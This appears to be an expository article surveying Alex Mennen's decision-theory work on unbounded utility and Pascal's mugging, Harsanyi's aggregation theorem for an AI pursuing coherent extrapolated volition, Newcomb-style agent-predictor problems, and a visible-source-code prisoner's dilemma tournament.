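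Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. Grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, it looks like 0, and grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, it looks like 1. The running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0. In the mugger's case, the swings also get bigger. Someone could insist on pairing universes of equal size, which favors refusing every time, but the Linear Utility Hypothesis gives no reason to add the terms in that order.

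A supporter of the leverage penalty could try to stop the regress by giving the mugger's claim a probability of about 1/N from the start. That figure follows from the self-sampling assumption, on which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from some class of the people who actually exist. The rival self-indication assumption also makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of people it puts in your position. Mennen argues that linear utility goes with the self-indication assumption.

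Suppose there is a 50% chance that only one person exists and a 50% chance that two do. Each person can take a bet that wins $1 if there are two people and loses $1.90 if there is one. If everyone follows a policy of accepting, they win $2 in total in the two-person world, so the policy's expected total is ½ × $2 − ½ × $1.90, or 5 cents. Accepting is worthwhile as long as the possible loss is less than $2. Someone who cares about the total should therefore bet as though the two-person world had a probability of 2/3, which is what the self-indication assumption gives, rather than the 1/2 given by the self-sampling assumption.

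Under the self-indication assumption, the probability that the mugger is honest is the expected number of people approached by honest muggers divided by the expected number approached by any mugger. If the expected population is infinite, both numbers are infinite and their ratio is undefined, so the probability doesn't converge either.

Some readers of the first post had concluded that they should accept linear utility and pay. Mennen disagreed, because paying can't have the higher expected utility if neither option has a well-defined one. Mennen had reached a verdict in the first post only by considering a few salient outcomes, and now called that a mistake. Mennen concluded in the follow-up that the Linear Utility Hypothesis "isn't actually compatible with any coherent preferences at all."

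This does not hold for every choice. An agent with linear utility can compare two options whose totals both diverge, as long as the difference between them is finite. If it can save ten birds or one, the rest of the universe contributes equally to both options and cancels out, so saving ten is better by nine birds. The method fails when the difference also diverges, as it does with the mugger. Anyone who takes remote possibilities of enormous effects seriously may face the same problem in many other choices.

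### A finite measure on the universe

The follow-up also describes a way to keep something close to linear utility. Suppose each part of the universe has a weight, or measure, and the weights add up to 1. Total utility is then the weighted sum (or integral) of the utility of what happens in each part. For example, if there are infinitely many planets with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each planet's utility is between −1 and 1, the total is also between −1 and 1, so expected utility always converges even though the universe is infinite.

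If your measure is 10^-100, the mugger can't control more than 10^100 times as much as you, because there isn't any more. For the mugger to control 3↑↑↑3 times your measure, yours would have to be no more than 1/3↑↑↑3, so you would be "morally smaller" than you thought. Mennen says you would refuse if you gave this less than a 10^-100 chance. The threshold should be lower, since $5 is worth far less than a life. If a life is worth $10 million, the threshold is about 5 × 10^-107. With either threshold, the measure limits the stakes but doesn't make the claim improbable, so an agent that gave the mugger the 10^-15 chance of honesty from Mennen's earlier example would still pay.

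Mennen was not convinced that a suitable measure exists. There might be a physical fact about how much "reality fluid" goes into each experience, but nobody can be certain of that, so people still need preferences for the case where there is no such fact. The measure might instead only express what someone cares about, but Mennen saw no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience somewhere else.

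One commenter thought that people have no choice. On Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists, each piece of the universe has infinitely many copies, and giving every copy the same positive weight makes the total infinite. The commenter asked what could replace a measure. Mennen had no general rule and expected any rule as restrictive as linear utility to be wrong, because human values are complicated.

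Another commenter argued that a measure can be natural without being physically real. With a complicated enough program, someone could interpret the pattern of a city's traffic lights as a mind, yet people don't value that "mind" the way they value one that is easy to find in the world. If people already care about how simply a mind can be located, a measure based on simplicity would be no stranger than that. Mennen agreed that such natural measures could exist but pointed out that an infinite universe might be the same everywhere. No location would then be easier to specify than any other, and a finite description couldn't pick out any of them.

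The same commenter questioned whether someone who accepts linear utility in a finite universe has to accept it in an infinite one. The two cases might call for different moral theories whose units of value can't be converted into each other. This would protect linear utility in the finite case, but the person would still need a way to choose when they don't know which kind of universe they are in.

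### Christiano's proof

The arguments from Savage and from closure both start with a utility function. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, does without one and doesn't even assume that preferences are complete or transitive. Christiano shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

- Antisymmetry: an agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
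- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes G₀, G₁, G₂, … in which a coin toss between G₀ and the next outcome is always better than having the current one for certain.
- Dominance: replacing every part of a mixture with something better makes the whole mixture better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Let X be the lottery that gives G₀ with probability 1/2, G₁ with probability 1/4, G₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace each Gₙ with a coin toss between G₀ and Gₙ₊₁. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than X. But the new lottery gives G₀ with probability 1/2 (half of the total), G₁ with probability 1/4 (half of the original 1/2), G₂ with probability 1/8 (half of the original 1/4), and so on. These are the same probabilities as in X, so X is better than itself.

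Sniffnoy wrote in *All of Sniffnoy's Comments + Replies* that this was more or less what Sniffnoy and Mennen had been pointing out for a long time. The proof goes further by showing that the conflict doesn't depend on how anyone assigns numbers to outcomes.

Christiano's stronger version applies when outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. It uses a weaker dominance condition, which says that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of +1, a 1/4 chance of −3, a 1/8 chance of +9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on. The terms in its expected utility are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, .... If we pair the terms from the start, every pair has a negative sum, so the lottery is a mixture of parts that are all worse than 0. If we leave the first term alone and pair the rest,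 every part is better than 0. The agent must therefore consider the lottery both worse and better than 0.

The easiest response is to give up unbounded utility, though Christiano points out that people can't simply decide what they value. Someone could instead treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but then an extra dollar in every possible world would be no improvement. Restricting lotteries to finitely many outcomes is also difficult, because even if each decision in your life had only finitely many possible results, you might face any of infinitely many decisions, and your parents' choices about how to raise you would affect them all. Christiano thought the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utility was to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, but later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

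A commenter on a follow-up post objected that almost every theory gives strange results for the St. Petersburg lottery, so one more is weak evidence against unbounded utility. Christiano replied that the result is a contradiction, which is worse than strange. Christiano had also run into the problem in practice. When utility was linear in population, questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress had no sensible answer, and this had turned Christiano against unbounded utility before the proofs did.

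The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting dominance over finite mixtures apply equally to infinite ones. One of those reasons is that an agent who violates dominance can lose money for nothing. Suppose you hold a St. Petersburg ticket with prizes in utility, and a genie is about to tell you what the ticket will pay. The amount will be finite, so once you hear it, you would give up the ticket and $100 for a fresh one. You know in advance that this would leave you with an equivalent ticket and $100 less, so you would pay the genie $50 to keep quiet.

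Nobody can offer such a ticket, so an agent is unlikely to be exploited. An updateless agent could also avoid exploitation by deciding beforehand which prizes to keep. But it couldn't use expected utility to choose the cutoff, because expected utility is infinite for every cutoff.

### Attempts to keep unbounded utility

One reply to these results is that they don't threaten unbounded utility as long as it is integrable, meaning that its expected value converges under the agent's probabilities, as it does with the prior proportional to 1/3^n. An agent can restrict itself to such lotteries and still mix finitely many of them or update on evidence. It cannot form every infinite mixture, so Christiano's proof doesn't apply. Mennen left room for this view in the follow-up, which asks for bounded utility "or at the very least" utility that grows slowly enough to converge on any lottery an agent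 could encounter. But the agent still has to justify a prior that makes huge outcomes so improbable.

*Utility need not be bounded* proposes replacing Savage's axioms with a set that permits unbounded utility. The new axioms admit the St. Petersburg lottery as a "second-class citizen", much as mathematicians allow functions whose integral is infinite, and they exclude from the start lotteries whose payoffs alternate in sign. The bound on utility therefore comes from Savage's choice of axioms, which answers the commenter who took his theorem as proof that utility must be bounded. The new axioms don't help an agent that believes it might face one of the excluded lotteries.

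Another LessWrong user holds that the utilities of single outcomes don't fully determine an agent's preferences over infinite lotteries, so the agent can give the lottery of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on any value it likes, within some consistency constraints. Mennen's 2013 agent relied on the same freedom when it valued a lottery above everything the lottery could produce. But whatever value the agent picks, it has to reject even Christiano's weaker dominance condition. The lottery can be written as a mixture of parts that are all better than 0 or as a mixture of parts that are all worse, so a value of 0 or less violates the condition for the first mixture, and a value above 0 violates it for the second.

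## Combining people's preferences, and agents that predict one another

A utility function describes the preferences of one agent. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen asks how to combine the utility functions of many people into one. An AI would have to do this to act on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want on reflection.

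The obvious method is to put everyone's utility on a common scale and add it up. Many people dislike this because of "utility monsters", beings that get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that the sum favors giving them everything. Mennen tells these people to learn to like adding, because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mennen's version has three axioms:

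1. Every person satisfies the VNM axioms, and so does the AI.
2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B. Both options can be gambles.
3. There is at least one pair of options A and B such that every person prefers A to B.

The AI therefore maximizes the expected value of c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utility functions and c₁ to cₙ are fixed weights.

Instead of the last two axioms, Harsanyi assumed that if every person is indifferent between A and B, so is the AI. Mennen derives this condition from the axioms. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers a gamble that gives C with a small probability and A otherwise to one that gives D with the same probability and B otherwise. So does the AI, however small the probability. By continuity, the AI can't prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't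 prefer A to B either.

Mennen gives the rest of the proof in the comments, using linear algebra. If there are m outcomes, a utility function is a row of m numbers, a gamble is a column of m probabilities, and their product is the gamble's expected utility. Let K be a row of ones, and suppose the AI's row S is not a linear combination of K and the people's rows. Then there is a column z whose product with K and with every person's row is zero, but whose product with S is not. The entries of z add to zero, so we can add a small multiple of z to a gamble that gives every outcome some probability and get another gamble. Every person is indifferent between these two gambles but the AI is not, which violates Harsanyi's condition. S must therefore be a linear combination of the people's rows and K, and K only adds a constant, which doesn't change any preferences.

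### Equality and the choice of weights

An AI that values equality for its own sake has this problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each get a utility of 1 from a prize and 0 otherwise, and the AI adds their utilities plus a bonus of 1 if they end up equal. One coin toss would decide which of them gets a prize, and another would decide whether both or neither do. Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two tosses because each gives them a 50% chance of a prize. But the AI values the first toss at 1 and the second at 2 (half of 3 plus half of 1). Now suppose the first toss is replaced by a gamble in which Ann alone wins with probability 49%, Bob alone wins with probability 49%, and both win with probability 2%. Ann and Bob each have a 51% chance in this gamble, so they both prefer it to the second toss. The AI values it at only 1.04, so it still chooses the second toss.

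Mennen thinks equality is good only because people are risk averse, which their utility functions already reflect. A commenter added that if anyone in the group cares about fairness, the designer can give that person's utility function more weight. Mennen agreed that something like this would be necessary and gave the example of an egoist, who cares only about their own welfare, and an altruist, who cares about the average of both people's welfare. If E and A are the welfare of the egoist and the altruist, their utilities are E and (E + A)/2. These add up to 1.5E + 0.5A, so plain addition gives the egoist's welfare three times the weight of the altruist's. The only way to weight both people's welfare equally is to ignore the egoist's utility function, and Mennen acknowledged that this might be the right choice.

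The theorem doesn't determine the weights. As the same commenter noticed, an AI that obeys one person and ignores everyone else satisfies the first two axioms. Mennen conceded that requiring a weighted sum doesn't exclude every bad way of combining preferences. The axioms guarantee that the weights are nonnegative only if the people's utility functions are linearly independent. Being able to choose the weights helps with utility monsters, since a monster's utility function can have a small weight. But people who accept the theorem can still disagree about almost everything behind their arguments over utility monsters.

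### Objections to the axioms

Several readers objected that humans don't satisfy the VNM axioms. Mennen replied that only a VNM-rational agent has coherent preferences, so the best available approach is to treat people as imperfectly following underlying coherent preferences. His claim about coherence is too strong, because someone can rank all certain outcomes consistently and still handle probabilities badly. Another reply was that CEV would first extrapolate people's preferences into rational ones. The theorem would then apply, but much of the problem becomes how to extrapolate.

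Another commenter pointed out that a bad result can be possible without being likely, and asked why a conflict that may never come up should decide the matter. Mennen answered that nobody could count on that. A designer would be tempted to add a special rule that the AI takes any option that is best in expectation for everyone. This rule would clearly improve the AI but make it violate the VNM axioms, so the original AI was worse than an irrational one. The argument is effective against an AI with an equality bonus. It also suggests that satisfying the VNM axioms may matter less than Mennen assumed, since the better AI violates them.

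Fairness raises the same doubt. Rolling a die is the fair way to give one of six people a slice of pie, but independence rules out preferring the roll, as it did with the parent's coin toss for the car. Mennen suggested replacing the requirement that the AI be VNM-rational with the requirement that no other decision rule be better for everyone in expectation, judged before anyone knows which choices the AI will face.

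Suppose an AI always helps whoever is worst off. Outcomes A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 4 to one person and 4, 1 and 0 to another. The AI will face a choice between A and B or between B and C, with equal probability. It picks B both times, so each person expects a utility of 1. An AI that maximizes the sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each person expects 2. Both people should therefore prefer the second AI before they know which choice it will face. But once they know the choice is between A and B, the first person would rather have the AI that picks B.

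After a commenter noticed it, Mennen also had to make explicit the theorem's assumption of a fixed population with fixed preferences. Mennen first suggested counting everyone alive at the singularity, when such an AI takes over. That would encourage people to have children who share their values and, as the commenter added, to kill people who don't. Mennen called this "a pretty good nail in the coffin" and proposed counting everyone alive at the time of the comment instead.

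The economist Amartya Sen had a more basic objection, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) examine in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. VNM utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and Sen saw no reason why they should also measure welfare. Suppose two people each choose gambles to maximize the expected square root of their welfare. Their VNM utilities add up to about 4.47 if both have a welfare of 5, but only 4 if one has 16 and the other has 0, so adding utilities favors the first outcome. A classical utilitarian would choose the second, because its total welfare is 16 rather than 10.

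Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, and whose ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. This person's VNM utility must be both a weighted sum of everyone's VNM utilities and an increasing function of total welfare. Over a wide enough range of outcomes, this is possible only if each person's VNM utility increases linearly with their welfare. It can't be the square root of their welfare, for example, because welfare levels of 5 and 5 have the same total as 10 and 0 but a different sum of square roots. Anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of people's welfare, though the weights need not be equal.

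The reply assumes that a utilitarian would defer to people's unanimous preferences about gambles, which someone with Sen's doubts could deny. Mennen's main argument is less vulnerable to Sen's objection, because CEV is about what people want and Mennen warns that twice as much utility needn't be twice as much goodness. The objection matters more in the case of the egoist and the altruist, where Mennen does compare amounts of welfare.

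### Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor

Mennen has also written about agents that have to predict one another. Much of this work starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. In the version the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a predictor who has never been wrong puts two closed boxes on a table. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second. But people who take only the second box leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both leave with $1,000. An agent following updateless decision theory takes only the second box, because that is the better policy to have when the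 predictor fills the boxes.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows far more than the agent. The "agent simulates predictor" problem reverses this by giving the agent enough computing power to run the predictor as a program and see what it predicted. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes the researcher Gary Drescher's statement of the problem and credits a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev.

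Suppose the agent runs the simulation and learns that the predictor expected it to take one box. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000, and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If the predictor expected it to take both, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing. The agent therefore takes both in either case. The predictor can't simulate all of this reasoning, but it can prove that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the big box empty. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1,000,000, so the extra computing power seems to hurt the agent.

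Mennen proposed an algorithm in which the agent can commit to taking one box before it finishes simulating the predictor. The commitment has to come early enough for the weaker predictor to simulate it. In the final version, the agent can also assign probabilities to mathematical claims it can't prove, such as the claim that the predictor's axioms, which are stronger than its own, are consistent. The agent compares its expected utility if it takes one box with its expected utility if it takes both.

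A commenter asked for a proof that this agent takes one box whenever it considers the predictor's axioms probably consistent. Mennen had no proof and had already mentioned a way the claim could fail. If the predictor has proved that the agent will take one box, then taking both would contradict a theorem, so the predictor's axioms would be inconsistent. The agent might therefore evaluate taking both boxes by imagining a world in which those axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything, including that the agent takes one box, so the agent could imagine finding the million dollars in the box anyway.

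Another objection used a variant in which the agent must output a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. The agent can't prove that any output is worth more than zero until it knows that the output's simulation is correct, so it was unclear when the agent could commit early. Mennen replied that the algorithm was meant to be a minimal solution, and that a modified agent could divide its output into pieces and choose each piece separately. It would need some rule for deciding which divisions to consider and how much computing power to use on each. Mennen then noticed that the agent might also have to prove in advance that it would produce the right simulation, which is hard for an agent that can't fully trust its own reasoning. A simpler subroutine, which the agent could predict more easily, could produce the simulation instead.

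In another variant, the simulation serves as a key, and the agent would apparently have to ignore conclusions it has already reached. The commenter asked what principle would justify this, and Mennen wrote, "I don't have a good answer to that."

### Committing to weaker reasoning

Mennen's post on legible reasoning looks at the same problem from the predictor's side. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose one agent reasons in a strong theory that proves a second agent's theory is sound. The second agent's theory can't prove the same about the first, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The second agent therefore can't simply accept the first's conclusions. But the first agent can choose to reason only in a third, weaker theory that the second agent's theory proves sound. If the first agent makes this choice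 quickly enough, the second can simulate the decision and confirm that it happened.

Suppose a predictor wants the agent to take one box. It commits to a weak theory that the agent trusts, then simulates the agent and predicts that the agent will do whatever it did in the simulation. A weak theory is enough because it takes very little logic to expect a program to give the same output twice. The agent simulates the predictor only as far as the commitment, concludes that the prediction will be correct, and takes one box.

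This solution depends on a cooperative predictor. Without one, an agent might still take one box if it considers the predictor's reasoning probably sound. If the reasoning is sound but the agent doesn't believe it, Mennen considers the problem somewhat unfair, because it means expecting good results from an agent with false beliefs. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a later post on whether the problem is fair. One reader said Mennen's idea was exactly what they had wanted for this problem, but asked how an agent would know when another agent was relying on a more limited theory.

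Mennen also applies the idea to an agent that keeps replacing itself with successors it can trust. Level 0 is an ordinary theory of arithmetic, and each higher level adds the assumption that all the levels below it are sound. An agent at level 10 can prove that a successor at level 9 or lower reasons soundly, but it can't prove this about a successor at level 10. Each successor must therefore be at a lower level, and the agent eventually runs out of levels.

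To postpone this, Mennen uses infinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first, ω, comes after every finite number. An agent at level ω can give its successor any finite level, such as a trillion, and doesn't have to choose it until it builds the successor. An agent at level ω + ω can put off that choice for as many generations as it likes. The sequence of successors always ends, but Mennen doesn't consider this a serious obstacle because the sequence can be astronomically long.

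The agent can also leave notes for its successors, labeling each note with the level of theory it used to check it. If an agent at level 10 checks a result at level 3, every successor at level 4 or higher can accept the result without proving it again.

### A tournament between programs

Mennen also ran a prisoner's dilemma contest in which programs had to predict one another. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the announcement, *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, each entrant could submit one program in the language Scheme, which would play one round against every other program. It could read its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C for cooperate or D for defect. The winner would get half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

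A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would benefit from failing to finish or from making an opponent fail. A commenter pointed out that a defector would still gain in the rankings if its opponent ran out of time instead of defecting. The defector would get 1 point either way, but the opponent would get 0 instead of 1. Mennen agreed but didn't expect this to matter much.

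In theory, programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate securely. One way is to write a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of this program will cooperate, given enough time to search for proofs. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so each program can prove that they both will. But each would need a theorem prover able to reason about itself and about the other program's prover, and a commenter warned that this was not the most promising approach for the tournament.

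*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored their opponents' source code and chose at random, and Sy's was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

Luck had a lot to do with this result. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. When a commenter ran the tournament another hundred times, all three averaged about 26. A program by Quinn came first with an average of 37.08, one by selbram came second with 36.15, and Sy's fell to third with 34.95. The other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

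Quinn's program cooperated with a simple program that always cooperated. Against anything else, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose a point. This used the loophole that Mennen had expected to be unimportant. The program by selbram was supposed to copy its opponent's behavior, but in the original tournament it defected in every round. All but two of the programs that cooperated with it there would also have cooperated with a program that always defects.

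Some entrants had written elaborate programs to outwit other elaborate programs, but many of their opponents did something simple. Awarding the prize only to the highest scorer may also have discouraged cooperation. One commenter pointed out that a group that wants first place should have its members sacrifice their points to one designated player, rather than try to earn the most points together.
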